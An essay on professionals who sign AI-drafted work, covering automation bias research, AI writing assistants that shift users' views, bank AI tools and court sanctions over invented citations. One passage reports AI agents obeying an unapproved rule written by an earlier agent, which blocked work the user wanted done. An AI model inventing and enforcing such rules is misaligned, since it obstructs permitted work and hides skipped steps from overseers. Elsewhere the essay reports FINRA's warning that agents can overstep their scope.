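Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which securities analysts or lawyers reviewed AI drafts with planted errors. In the nearest legal study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested software instead of people. They inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5 did best, finding 84.4% of the errors, but it scored only 55.0% on a measure that also penalizes false alarms. That implies about three in five of its warnings were wrong, so a lawyer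 who used such a checker would waste a lot of time on sound citations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

In finance, researchers have evaluated AI drafts and analysts' forecasts, but not how well people review the drafts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), from JPMorganChase, compared investment reports by four leading AI research agents with professional analysts' work. The AI reports were well structured and full of explicit numbers, but they justified their assumptions poorly and contained significant hallucinations (invented or false claims).

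*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that analysts made less accurate forecasts after they gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet. The paper attributes the decline to analysts having more information than they could process, rather than to their publishing AI text without proper review, because the information in their reports still predicted companies' earnings. If so, the problem was the analysts' judgment more than their fact-checking.

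### Reviewers who relax when the system is good

A machine can improve people's work overall and still make them worse at noticing its mistakes. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

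The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they guessed was about 82% when it was 94%. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without the aid, with an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68.

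By the same logic, AI drafts could make a firm's research more accurate on average while its analysts become worse at spotting the remaining errors. To test whether better AI worsens this problem, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them judge job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put less effort and time into the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. He attributes this to people gaining less from paying attention as the AI improves.

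The same incentive applies to checking a report. If 1% of a system's factual claims are wrong, an analyst has to check about 100 claims to find one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the analyst has to check about 1,000. At 30 seconds a claim, that takes more than eight hours, most of it spent confirming that the system was right.

People also dislike this kind of work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on answers where they understood the AI's weaknesses. An analyst could likewise start with the few assumptions that drive the price target,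 but this works only if the analyst knows where the system tends to fail.

### How many errors would survive

The effect of a reviewer's catch rate on the published report is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a draft makes 200 factual claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. Each claim then has a 0.4% chance of being wrong and getting past the reviewer. The chance that none of the 200 does so is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one error survives is about 55%. In general, with *n* claims, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the chance is:

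1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

| Error rate in the draft | Share of errors caught | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 74% |
| 1% | 60% | 55% |
| 1% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.1% | None | 18% |

The first row uses about the average rate at which doctors caught errors in the patient-message experiment. That rate was for whole messages, so it is only a rough guide to how often reviewers would catch errors in single claims in a report.

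If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, some of the improvement is lost. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors lets 40% through, so one who stopped checking would let through 2.5 times as many. But if the system made a tenth as many errors, the chance of a surviving error would still fall from 55% to 18% with no review. Complacency therefore doesn't necessarily make the published research worse.

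A reviewer who catches 95% of errors lets one in twenty through. If the AI system's error rate falls tenfold but the reviewer starts catching fewer than half of the errors, more errors reach readers than before. A firm with excellent analysts should therefore worry more about complacency than a firm whose analysts already caught few errors.

The report in the bottom row of the table is more accurate than those in the top two, although nobody has checked it. Its reader is better off because of the system rather than the signer. The signature doesn't show why the report is accurate, and the signer would be no more likely than the reader to notice if a software update made the system worse.

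The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But one misread loan agreement could make a dozen claims wrong, so errors would be concentrated in fewer reports. The calculation also treats all errors as equally important. If only one error in ten would change the rating, the chance that such an error survives in the 60% case with a 1% error rate is about 8%, not 55%. But reviewers may well catch a smaller share of those errors, since a mistaken assumption about growth is harder to check than a date. The calculation also doesn't count omissions, because it covers only the 200 claims in the draft.

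### What people have to answer for

Being answerable can make people check a machine's output more carefully, but what they are answerable for seems to matter. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with a task in which participants could make both kinds of mistake from the NASA experiment, missing events that the machine didn't announce and following advice that other information contradicted. Participants showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

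The analyst's certificate, by contrast, is about whether the analyst believes the stated views. An analyst who expects to be asked whether they believed a claim has less reason to look up the interest rate on a loan than one who expects to be asked how they know it.

Professionals may also respond less than students do to being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better, but that may only mean conscientious pilots are careful whatever an experimenter tells them. Pilots also answer for their aircraft every working day, so an experimenter could add little to the responsibility they already had. Analysts who have clients, supervisors and a reputation to consider are probably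 more like the pilots than the students.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as the task and interface. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2000 experiment with people who approve text from a language model. Such a test would need to separate accountability for accuracy from accountability for sincerity, since a certificate could require either.

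### Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

An analyst who catches every error in a draft may still get their opinion from it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favor social media for half of these participants and oppose it for the other half.

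The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue for its side. Participants who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted, though less than those who rushed, so laziness alone does not explain the effect. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount.

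Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% thought so when it agreed with them. When it disagreed with them, 30% did, and only about a fifth of that group believed it had influenced their argument. One weakness of the study is that the researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it.

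*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People with a biased assistant moved almost half a point toward its position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias made no difference, either before or after they used the assistant.

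The second study also found that the suggestions influenced people less when they only read them as fixed text. This is somewhat reassuring for analysts who receive a finished draft, because they are closer to readers than to co-writers. Analysts who revise the draft with the system may be influenced more, even though they do more of the work. But a twelve-page report that argues for a rating could persuade a reader far more than a few suggested sentences, and neither study tested anything that long.

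Forming a view before seeing the AI's draft offers only partial protection. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had made biased. Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from rating shares, and an analyst with a worked-out forecast has better reasons to hold firm than someone who has looked briefly at some faces. But an analyst who starts with the draft lacks even the independent first answer that the participants had.

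### Approving a draft as one's own opinion

People readily accept AI text as a statement of their own opinion, even when they have already written one. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions. For each question, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then used one of these three answers to write another paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

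Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph for communicating their opinion in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Other people who read the paragraphs without knowing their origin rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions, on scales of 0 to 100. The effect on confidence was largest, at about 18 points, for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded least sure. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did. In a follow-up experiment, warning people about this did not make them edit more or change which version they preferred.

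For securities research, the change in confidence may matter most. An analyst who thinks a share is just about worth buying could approve a draft that makes a much stronger case for it. The buy rating would still match the analyst's view, but a client may invest more than the analyst's actual confidence justifies. The distortion was roughly half as large when the AI rewrote the participant's whole paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons. Analysts who write out their view before the system drafts the report may therefore get a draft that is closer to it.

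A reviewer can also accept a text without knowing what is in it. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which fluent AI help left people feeling strongly that they understood, though they learned the least. An analyst in that position would feel ready to sign a report but might struggle to explain its rating to a client a week later. Asking analysts about the company is therefore a better test than asking whether they understand the report.

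These experiments come close to testing what would have happened if the same analyst had received a draft that argued for the opposite rating. In the social media study, participants got one of two assistants at random, and the two groups ended up with different opinions on average. The favorable assistant raised agreement by only ten percentage points, so most participants would probably have given the same answer with either one. But those whose opinion depended on the assistant had no obvious way to tell, and anyone who asked them whether they were sincere would have had no obvious way to tell either.

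The share of such people could be higher among analysts who are new to covering a company. Almost everyone has some experience of social media, but an analyst who has just taken over coverage of a food company may know little about it beyond what is in the draft. Such an analyst could come to believe whichever rating was in the draft, and certify it truthfully.

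## AI drafts that professionals have already signed

Analysts already sign research that AI helped to produce, but nobody seems to have counted how often the recommendation came from the AI. Regulators and banks describe the tools in some detail but rarely mention who formed the view. There is a much fuller record for lawyers, who have filed AI drafts in court since at least 2023. Judges have punished many of these lawyers for what the drafts contained.

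### What AI does in research departments

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, says that the most common use of generative AI among its member firms is to summarize long documents and extract facts from them. An analyst who asks for a summary of a company's annual report still forms the opinion, but may never consider a loan that the summary leaves out.

FINRA's report for 2027 gives more attention to AI agents. According to Almazora, FINRA warned that agents can go beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. It suggested that firms limit the systems an agent can reach, log its activity in detail and decide who has the authority to shut it down. The report's finding that a quarter of members use generative AI is a poor guide to how many use it for research, because it covers any use in any department and many of those firms probably publish little research.

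The advisory firm Celent gives a timeline of the tools that the Swiss bank UBS built for its analysts. The first, in late 2023, generated "hook" text. UBS added scripts for client calls and videos during 2024, and a "first read" generator for companies' earnings at the end of that year. In late 2025, it piloted a chatbot called Ask UBS Research.

The bank's best-known tool makes videos. The software company Synthesia records an analyst's face and voice in a studio. A language model then writes a script from the analyst's report, and an avatar of the analyst performs it. Finextra's *UBS rolls out AI avatars of its analysts* reported that about 35 of 720 analysts had avatars. In Swissinfo's *UBS deploys AI analyst clones*, Scott Solomon, the investment bank's head of global research technology, says the videos meet client demand and save analysts time. Prakash (2025), in *European bank UBS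 is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars*, adds that the bank wants its analysts to spend that time on more productive projects.

UBS publishes about 50,000 research documents a year and used to turn 1,000 of them into videos, according to the business school IMD. It aims to use AI-generated avatars to raise the number of videos to 5,000. Identity Week's *AI generated avatars serve clients of Swiss lender UBS* reports that analysts have to review the material before clients see it.

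In the avatar videos, the analyst forms a view and writes it down before the AI rewords it, so the belief test is easier to pass than with an AI draft. But the rewording can make the view sound more confident, as with the British adults' political opinions, so the avatar could present a lukewarm buy rating as an enthusiastic one. Reviewing the script also takes time from analysts who already produce about 69 documents each a year, if the bank's figures for documents and analysts are comparable. The earnings generator is closer to the case of an analyst who receives a finished draft, because a machine may write the first account of a company's results that the analyst reads.

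Other banks' accounts mostly concern different work. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes agents that remind financial advisers about a client's maturing annuity, and "digital employees" at BNY with their own logins and human managers. The exception is a JPMorgan research note from July 2026, which presented eight AI agents that sort market conditions into four types, such as stagflation, and move money between assets accordingly. In tests on about two decades of past data, all eight beat a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. These results are weak evidence that the agents can forecast, because the language models' training data may have covered those years.

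The JPMorgan note also suggests that a report can publish an AI agent's opinion honestly by attributing it to the agent. The analyst then has to certify only a belief that the agent performed well in tests, which doesn't require sharing its current opinion of the market.

### How many reports contain AI text

Two papers give very different impressions of how common AI is in published research. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024. The detector found AI-generated text in 105 of them, or 0.3%, and classed 38 as fully or primarily AI-generated. *Generative AI for Analysts* found that the share of reports citing the data company FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after FactSet added generative AI to its platform in December 2023.

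Neither number measures the share of reports that began as AI drafts. A detector recognizes wording, so it will miss an analyst who takes the argument and the rating from an AI system and rewords them. A citation of FactSet shows that the analyst used its data, but not necessarily its AI. Both measurements also stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work, so the share today could be far higher than 0.3%.

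*Generative AI for Analysts* cites a 2025 survey by Christ and colleagues in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research. Only 9% said it improved their forecasts, and 55% were concerned about accuracy or bias.

### Richer reports and worse forecasts

FactSet's launch of its Mercury platform gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. Mercury answers questions in plain language from FactSet's own databases and builds charts and presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period, adjusting for the analyst, the brokerage firm, the company and the date. The sample contained 46,853 pairs, each made up of a report and a company it covered, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerage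 firms.

The reports that cited FactSet became richer, drawing on 26% more sources, covering 24% more topics and using 21% more analytical methods. Analysts were also more likely to publish them within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. Investors also traded less on these reports, with abnormal trading volume falling by about a fifth of the sample's average.

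Accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts, those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. The loss was weak or absent among the rest. The researchers then gave the same information to a random forest, a statistical program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts' reports, which supports the paper's explanation that the analysts were overloaded.

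One weakness of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that analysts chose when to cite FactSet. If they used the new platform mainly on rushed days or for companies that were hard to forecast, much the same pattern could appear even if the AI did no harm. The researchers found no similar change among reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, which makes an industry-wide trend unlikely but does not rule out this kind of selection.

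If the finding holds, it is a problem for anyone who relies on the certificate. The certificates on these reports were probably true, because an overloaded analyst can sincerely believe a poor forecast. The added sources and methods could also mislead readers about the grounds for the forecast. A report with 24 sources instead of 19, roughly the change in the raw averages, looks like the work of a more careful analyst, but the analyst may only have had more to read.

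One response to the study is a small example of what a reviewer can miss. In *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, published in his investment newsletter on November 24, Klement (2026) described the added sources, topics and methods and the faster publication, and concluded that AI improves investment analysis. He warned that the study had not checked for hallucinations but did not mention that forecasts had become less accurate. His figures for the gains match the paper's, so a reviewer who checked only those figures would have approved the post.

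### Ten analysts and two opinions

The next day, Klement (2026) discussed a less favorable study in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models make similar investment decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a share's recent trend, its volatility, analysts' opinions of it and its price relative to fair value. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and fair value, then measured how closely the remainders agreed between models.

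More capable models agreed with each other more, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built both. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. Klement took the result to mean that a capable model gives the same answer whatever the market is doing, but the study measured agreement between models, not whether a single model's answers stay the same as the market changes.

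Agreement matters because investors often compare several analysts' opinions. Averaging *N* opinions removes their individual quirks but not the quirks they share. If σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ the average correlation between models, the variance of the average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as *N* grows. In the study, one model's variance was 0.021, of which the part that does not shrink was 0.010. Suppose ten brokerage firms publish ratings that ten such models drafted. If the models were independent, averaging the ratings would reduce the variance to 0.0021. With the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured, it would fall only to about 0.011, roughly the same as averaging two independent opinions. A client who sees ten personal certificates would reasonably count ten opinions. All ten certificates could be true, because Regulation AC does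 not require analysts to certify that their views are independent of other analysts' views.

Shared habits are not always harmful. In the same study's simulated market, prices followed fair value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The benefit vanished when every model received commentary with the same false claim that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error then reached five to seven times the baseline. The simulation had only one asset and three models, none of which wrote research. But analysts who sign drafts from similar systems could repeat one another's mistakes if those systems read the same inaccurate news story.

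Models can share habits and still give unstable ratings. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment on the 100 largest US stocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash read either managers' discussions of their results or transcripts of earnings calls, then recommended buying, holding or selling. Running it again on the same text changed its recommendation in about 11% of cases for the discussions and 9% for the calls. At those rates, if an analyst signed fifty such drafts a year, a second run would have changed the rating in about five of them.

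### An error that the finished report would not show

Researchers who build AI into their own work have found faults that a reader of the final document could hardly detect. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026), a post on the blog of the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes one quarterly cycle covering about twenty companies. Lozovoy's team had designed the process carefully, separating calculations, judgment and evidence from the companies' filings, and asking the same questions about every company in the same order.

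In one failure, two sentences that an AI agent wrote as a working thought ended up in a record of the rules governing the process. Nobody had approved them as a rule, but nothing marked them as provisional, so later agents obeyed them. The supposed rule eventually blocked work that Lozovoy wanted done. He found that the process also had to preserve things the team had barely considered, such as which source took precedence, whether an agent had actually carried out an action, and whether unfinished work still looked unfinished.

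This is one team's experience, and he calls most of the failures mundane, which should worry a signer. Someone can check an invented interest rate against the company's filing. But if an agent skips a check because of a rule nobody made, the report may contain no false sentences, and Clara could trace every figure to its source without learning that the system had left out a step.

### What China's securities association found

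In October 2026 the Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, sent brokerage firms a report on their research business in 2025. According to a news item in 证券时报, *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容*, the report found that firms commonly had not defined where analysts could use AI in research and had no requirements for the AI material they used. It also found that some analysts had publicly presented unverified AI-generated material containing errors, which the association thought had damaged the profession's credibility.

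The association recommended that firms set up internal controls to check AI output for truth, logic and compliance. It also called for a ban on analysts directly adopting unverified AI-generated data, opinions, market projections or research conclusions. Because the ban would cover opinions and conclusions, it would require more than fact-checking. An analyst can look up the source of a figure, but it is less obvious how they would verify a conclusion, except by working through the reasons for it. The association has also drafted conduct rules that would forbid bankers who sponsor share offerings from substituting AI output for professional judgment.

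In *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*, a column in the same newspaper, 李 (2026) went further than the news item. He wrote that some analysts had signed and published reports containing government policies and industry data that an AI had invented, including policies with the wrong dates and data that nobody could trace. He attributed this partly to cuts in the commissions that mutual funds pay, which have squeezed research departments and made AI a tempting way to save money. He also argued that such errors often get published because firms don't keep track of their sources, so public information, notes from company visits and AI material are already mixed together when a reviewer sees them.

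Li treats the ban as a red line regulators have drawn, whereas the news item presents it as a recommendation. Neither source names an analyst, a firm or a penalty. No regulator anywhere seems to have publicly disciplined an analyst for signing an AI-drafted research report. The SEC's early AI cases concerned other conduct. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

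### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers in US federal courts also sign what they file, and since 1983 they have certified by signing that they first made a reasonable inquiry. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

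This is a basis test, and it is close to the reverse of the analyst's certificate, which requires the analyst to believe the recommendation but not to certify any inquiry. A lawyer has to make the inquiry but may argue for a client who the lawyer privately thinks deserves to lose. If Clara were a lawyer and her AI drafted a brief, a court would ask what she had looked up, not how convincing she found the brief.

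Who can be sanctioned under the rule has also changed. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a court could sanction only the individual who signed, not the law firm, because the duty was personal and the signer could not delegate it. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances. Federal courts can now sanction both, which suggests that a securities regulator could also hold both the analyst and the firm responsible.

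### From *Mata* to *Johnson*

In the first famous case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited.

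In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to the judges named as authors in the invented decisions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned them. LoDuca had trusted a longtime colleague and had not used ChatGPT, but that did not excuse him under Rule 11.

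Later courts spelled out what the signer has to do. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan used the firm's in-house AI tool to draft a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases were not real. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on a document they had not read. They were in Ben's position, and the court punished them without having to decide what they believed.

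By July 2025 at least one judge had concluded that fines of this size were not working. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers defending a former head of Alabama's prison system filed two motions with invented citations. One of the lawyers, Matthew Reeves, had added the citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts without checking them. He had not followed his firm's AI policy. Judge Anna Manasco did not sanction the firm, but she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them show her order to their clients, and to opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

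Two of the three lawyers had not used AI. One had prepared the drafts, and the other led the team and had not reviewed the motions filed under his name. Manasco acted under the court's inherent power because Rule 11 does not cover disputes over the exchange of evidence. She observed that there would be fewer earlier cases to cite if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers.

### Whether the penalties have worked

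Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that involve AI-invented material, mostly citations. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and 509 by early November of that year, and it has grown since. Many of the litigants represented themselves and had no professional license at risk. But lawyers were still appearing in the database two years after *Mata*, even though that case had been widely reported outside the profession.

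The total can rise even if penalties work. The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often an invented citation survives their review, and how often somebody notices and a judge writes about it. The count roughly quadrupled in less than six months. If AI drafting and detection had each doubled in that time, the count would have quadrupled with no change in how carefully people checked. If AI drafting had tripled while detection doubled, the same increase would mean that the share of AI-drafted filings with an invented citation left in them had fallen by a third. Nobody has published good enough figures on AI drafting or detection to tell which of these happened.

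Detection of invented citations almost certainly improved after *Mata*, because lawyers had a reason to look for them. Before then, an invented citation that persuaded the reader might well have passed unnoticed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated, but refused to award costs to the other side because its lawyers had not noticed. In a case against the insurer State Farm the same year, a retired judge serving as special master admitted that some invented authorities had persuaded him until he tried to look them up. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000 but did not punish the individual lawyers.

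A researcher could settle the question with a random sample of filings from each quarter since 2022. Software could flag citations that match no known case, and a person could confirm that they were invented, so detection would stay constant over time. The share of filings with an invented citation would still rise as more lawyers used AI, so the researcher would also need to know which filings AI had helped to draft. So far, penalties and publicity have not made checking universal, even though the check is easy and the lawyer's name is on the document. They may still have made it more common than it would otherwise have been.

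This should lower expectations of the analyst's certificate as a deterrent. A lawyer who files an invented case faces an opponent who is paid to find it, a judge who may look it up, and a growing list of colleagues who were caught. An analyst who signs an unread report faces no such opponent or judge and has only one precedent, from 2016, as a warning.

### Why the courts have cases and securities regulators do not

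A legal citation gives a volume and page, or a docket number, so anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether the case exists. If it doesn't, the judge can establish the error without the lawyer's emails, and the lawyer cannot defend it as something on which reasonable people might disagree.

Parts of a research report are just as easy to check. Readers can look up whether the policies and industry data that Li describes exist, and a company's filing shows whether its bank extended a loan. But a research report has no opponent looking for errors. A client who likes the recommendation has little reason to verify the footnotes, and a company has no reason to complain about errors that flatter it. Outsiders do sometimes check. In October 2025 the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after an academic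 noticed references to works that did not exist. The case concerned those references, not whether anyone at Deloitte held the report's opinions.

Readers cannot look up whether an analyst had formed the opinion about a share that he or she signed. If a company rated a buy later disappoints, the research behind the rating may have been careful, careless or nonexistent. Only the drafting records or the analyst's own answers could show that the analyst had no view.

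Courts have hardly begun to deal with this problem. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief in which every citation is real, but who never considered whether the argument was good, will not normally appear in Charlotin's database. Judges' orders are more like analysts' opinions, because a judge who signs an order is supposed to have reached its conclusion. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew seriously flawed orders after lawyers in the cases spotted misquotations and facts that did not match the record. Both judges later explained that members of their staff had used AI. If the drafts had been accurate, nobody outside the judges' chambers would have had reason to ask who had decided the matter.

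## Procedures that would make a signature testable

If a report has no obvious mistakes, an outsider checking whether the analyst held its view needs evidence that would be missing if the analyst had skipped the thinking. Several procedures could produce such evidence, but few are well supported by research. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most proposals for making people answerable for language models' output are supported by argument rather than measurement.

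### A view on record before the draft arrives

The analyst could record a rating and two or three main reasons, with a time stamp, before opening the draft. An outsider could then compare that view with the published one, much as investigators compared Grom's remarks with his rating.

Judging first also seems to protect people from bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. When the system was wrong, those who had already given their own verdict were more accurate than those who saw its assessment first.

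The protection is unreliable, though. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates first and still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three techniques for making people think before accepting AI advice all failed.

When the AI is good, people who form their own judgment before consulting it may make worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an AI system either before or after making their own assessment. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who consulted the AI first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps. Doctors who judged first took about a minute longer on cases that took ten or eleven minutes, but this difference could have been due to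 chance.

The drafting system should not see the analyst's recorded view. In a simulation by Lopez, Everett and colleagues (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026), at least three of the possible diagnoses from AI models working alone matched a doctor's in 65.8% of runs. The share rose to 93.5% when the models saw the doctor's reasoning, although the prompt still asked for an independent analysis. An analyst who types "I think this is a buy" into the prompt may therefore get agreement that means very little. The system could produce its first draft without the analyst's view and use it only for revisions.

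An analyst can evade the procedure by asking another chatbot first and copying its rating. This is easier to spot across many reports. If the analyst's first rating never differs from the draft's, a supervisor should ask whether the analyst looked at an AI's answer first. If the two ratings differ in 30 of 100 reports and the published rating follows the draft all 30 times, the system seems to be deciding, although the analyst may have been persuaded each time.

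### Sources for the figures

A firm could also require a link from every figure in the draft to a page of a filing or to a calculation, so that anyone could repeat the analyst's check. The links are useful only if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than working it out.

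Setting up the links takes work, and a link can lead to a real page that does not support the figure. The analyst may also never open it. The record should therefore name the person who confirmed that each page supports its figure, and someone else should reopen a sample of the links. Links cannot settle judgments, such as the multiple of 20 times earnings, so the report should label them as judgments, as Lozovoy's team did.

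### Prompts, versions and edits

FINRA suggests that firms monitoring generative AI consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. Without the version, nobody can repeat the run that produced a rating. These logs would also show any reruns.

Storing logs is cheap, but being watched can change how people work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. To match that drop, the researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. Analysts whose firms log everything might reject sound suggestions to look independent, or use a chatbot on their own phones, where the firm keeps no log.

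A full log is also tedious to read. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that scientists keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. For an analyst, one entry might read: "The system proposed 20 times earnings. I kept it because the two closest competitors trade at 19 and 21." An examiner could check that entry in minutes.

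### Reasons for agreeing

If a firm asks for an explanation only when an analyst overrules the system, agreeing becomes the easy option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement too.

Some questions reduce overreliance on an AI system more than others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which they reviewed an AI system's plan. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit. A firm could therefore ask only which assumptions a rating depends on.

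The obvious way around this is to have the AI write the answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) warns that an entry in a record may describe a decision or merely decorate it. It mainly proposes that an AI agent state, with each decision, the condition that would reverse it. Analysts could do the same. If Clara writes that she would cut the food company to "hold" if its bank raised the interest rate, anyone can see whether she reconsiders when that happens. An AI could write that sentence for her too, but she would still have to act on it months later.

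### Checks by people who did not sign

An independent checker could re-examine a random sample of approved reports to estimate how often the system's drafts are wrong, and so how often a careful analyst should change them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with its measured error rate. If 5% of drafts have the wrong rating, the chance that 100 drafts all have the right one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an analyst who has approved 100 drafts without changing a rating has almost certainly let a wrong one through.

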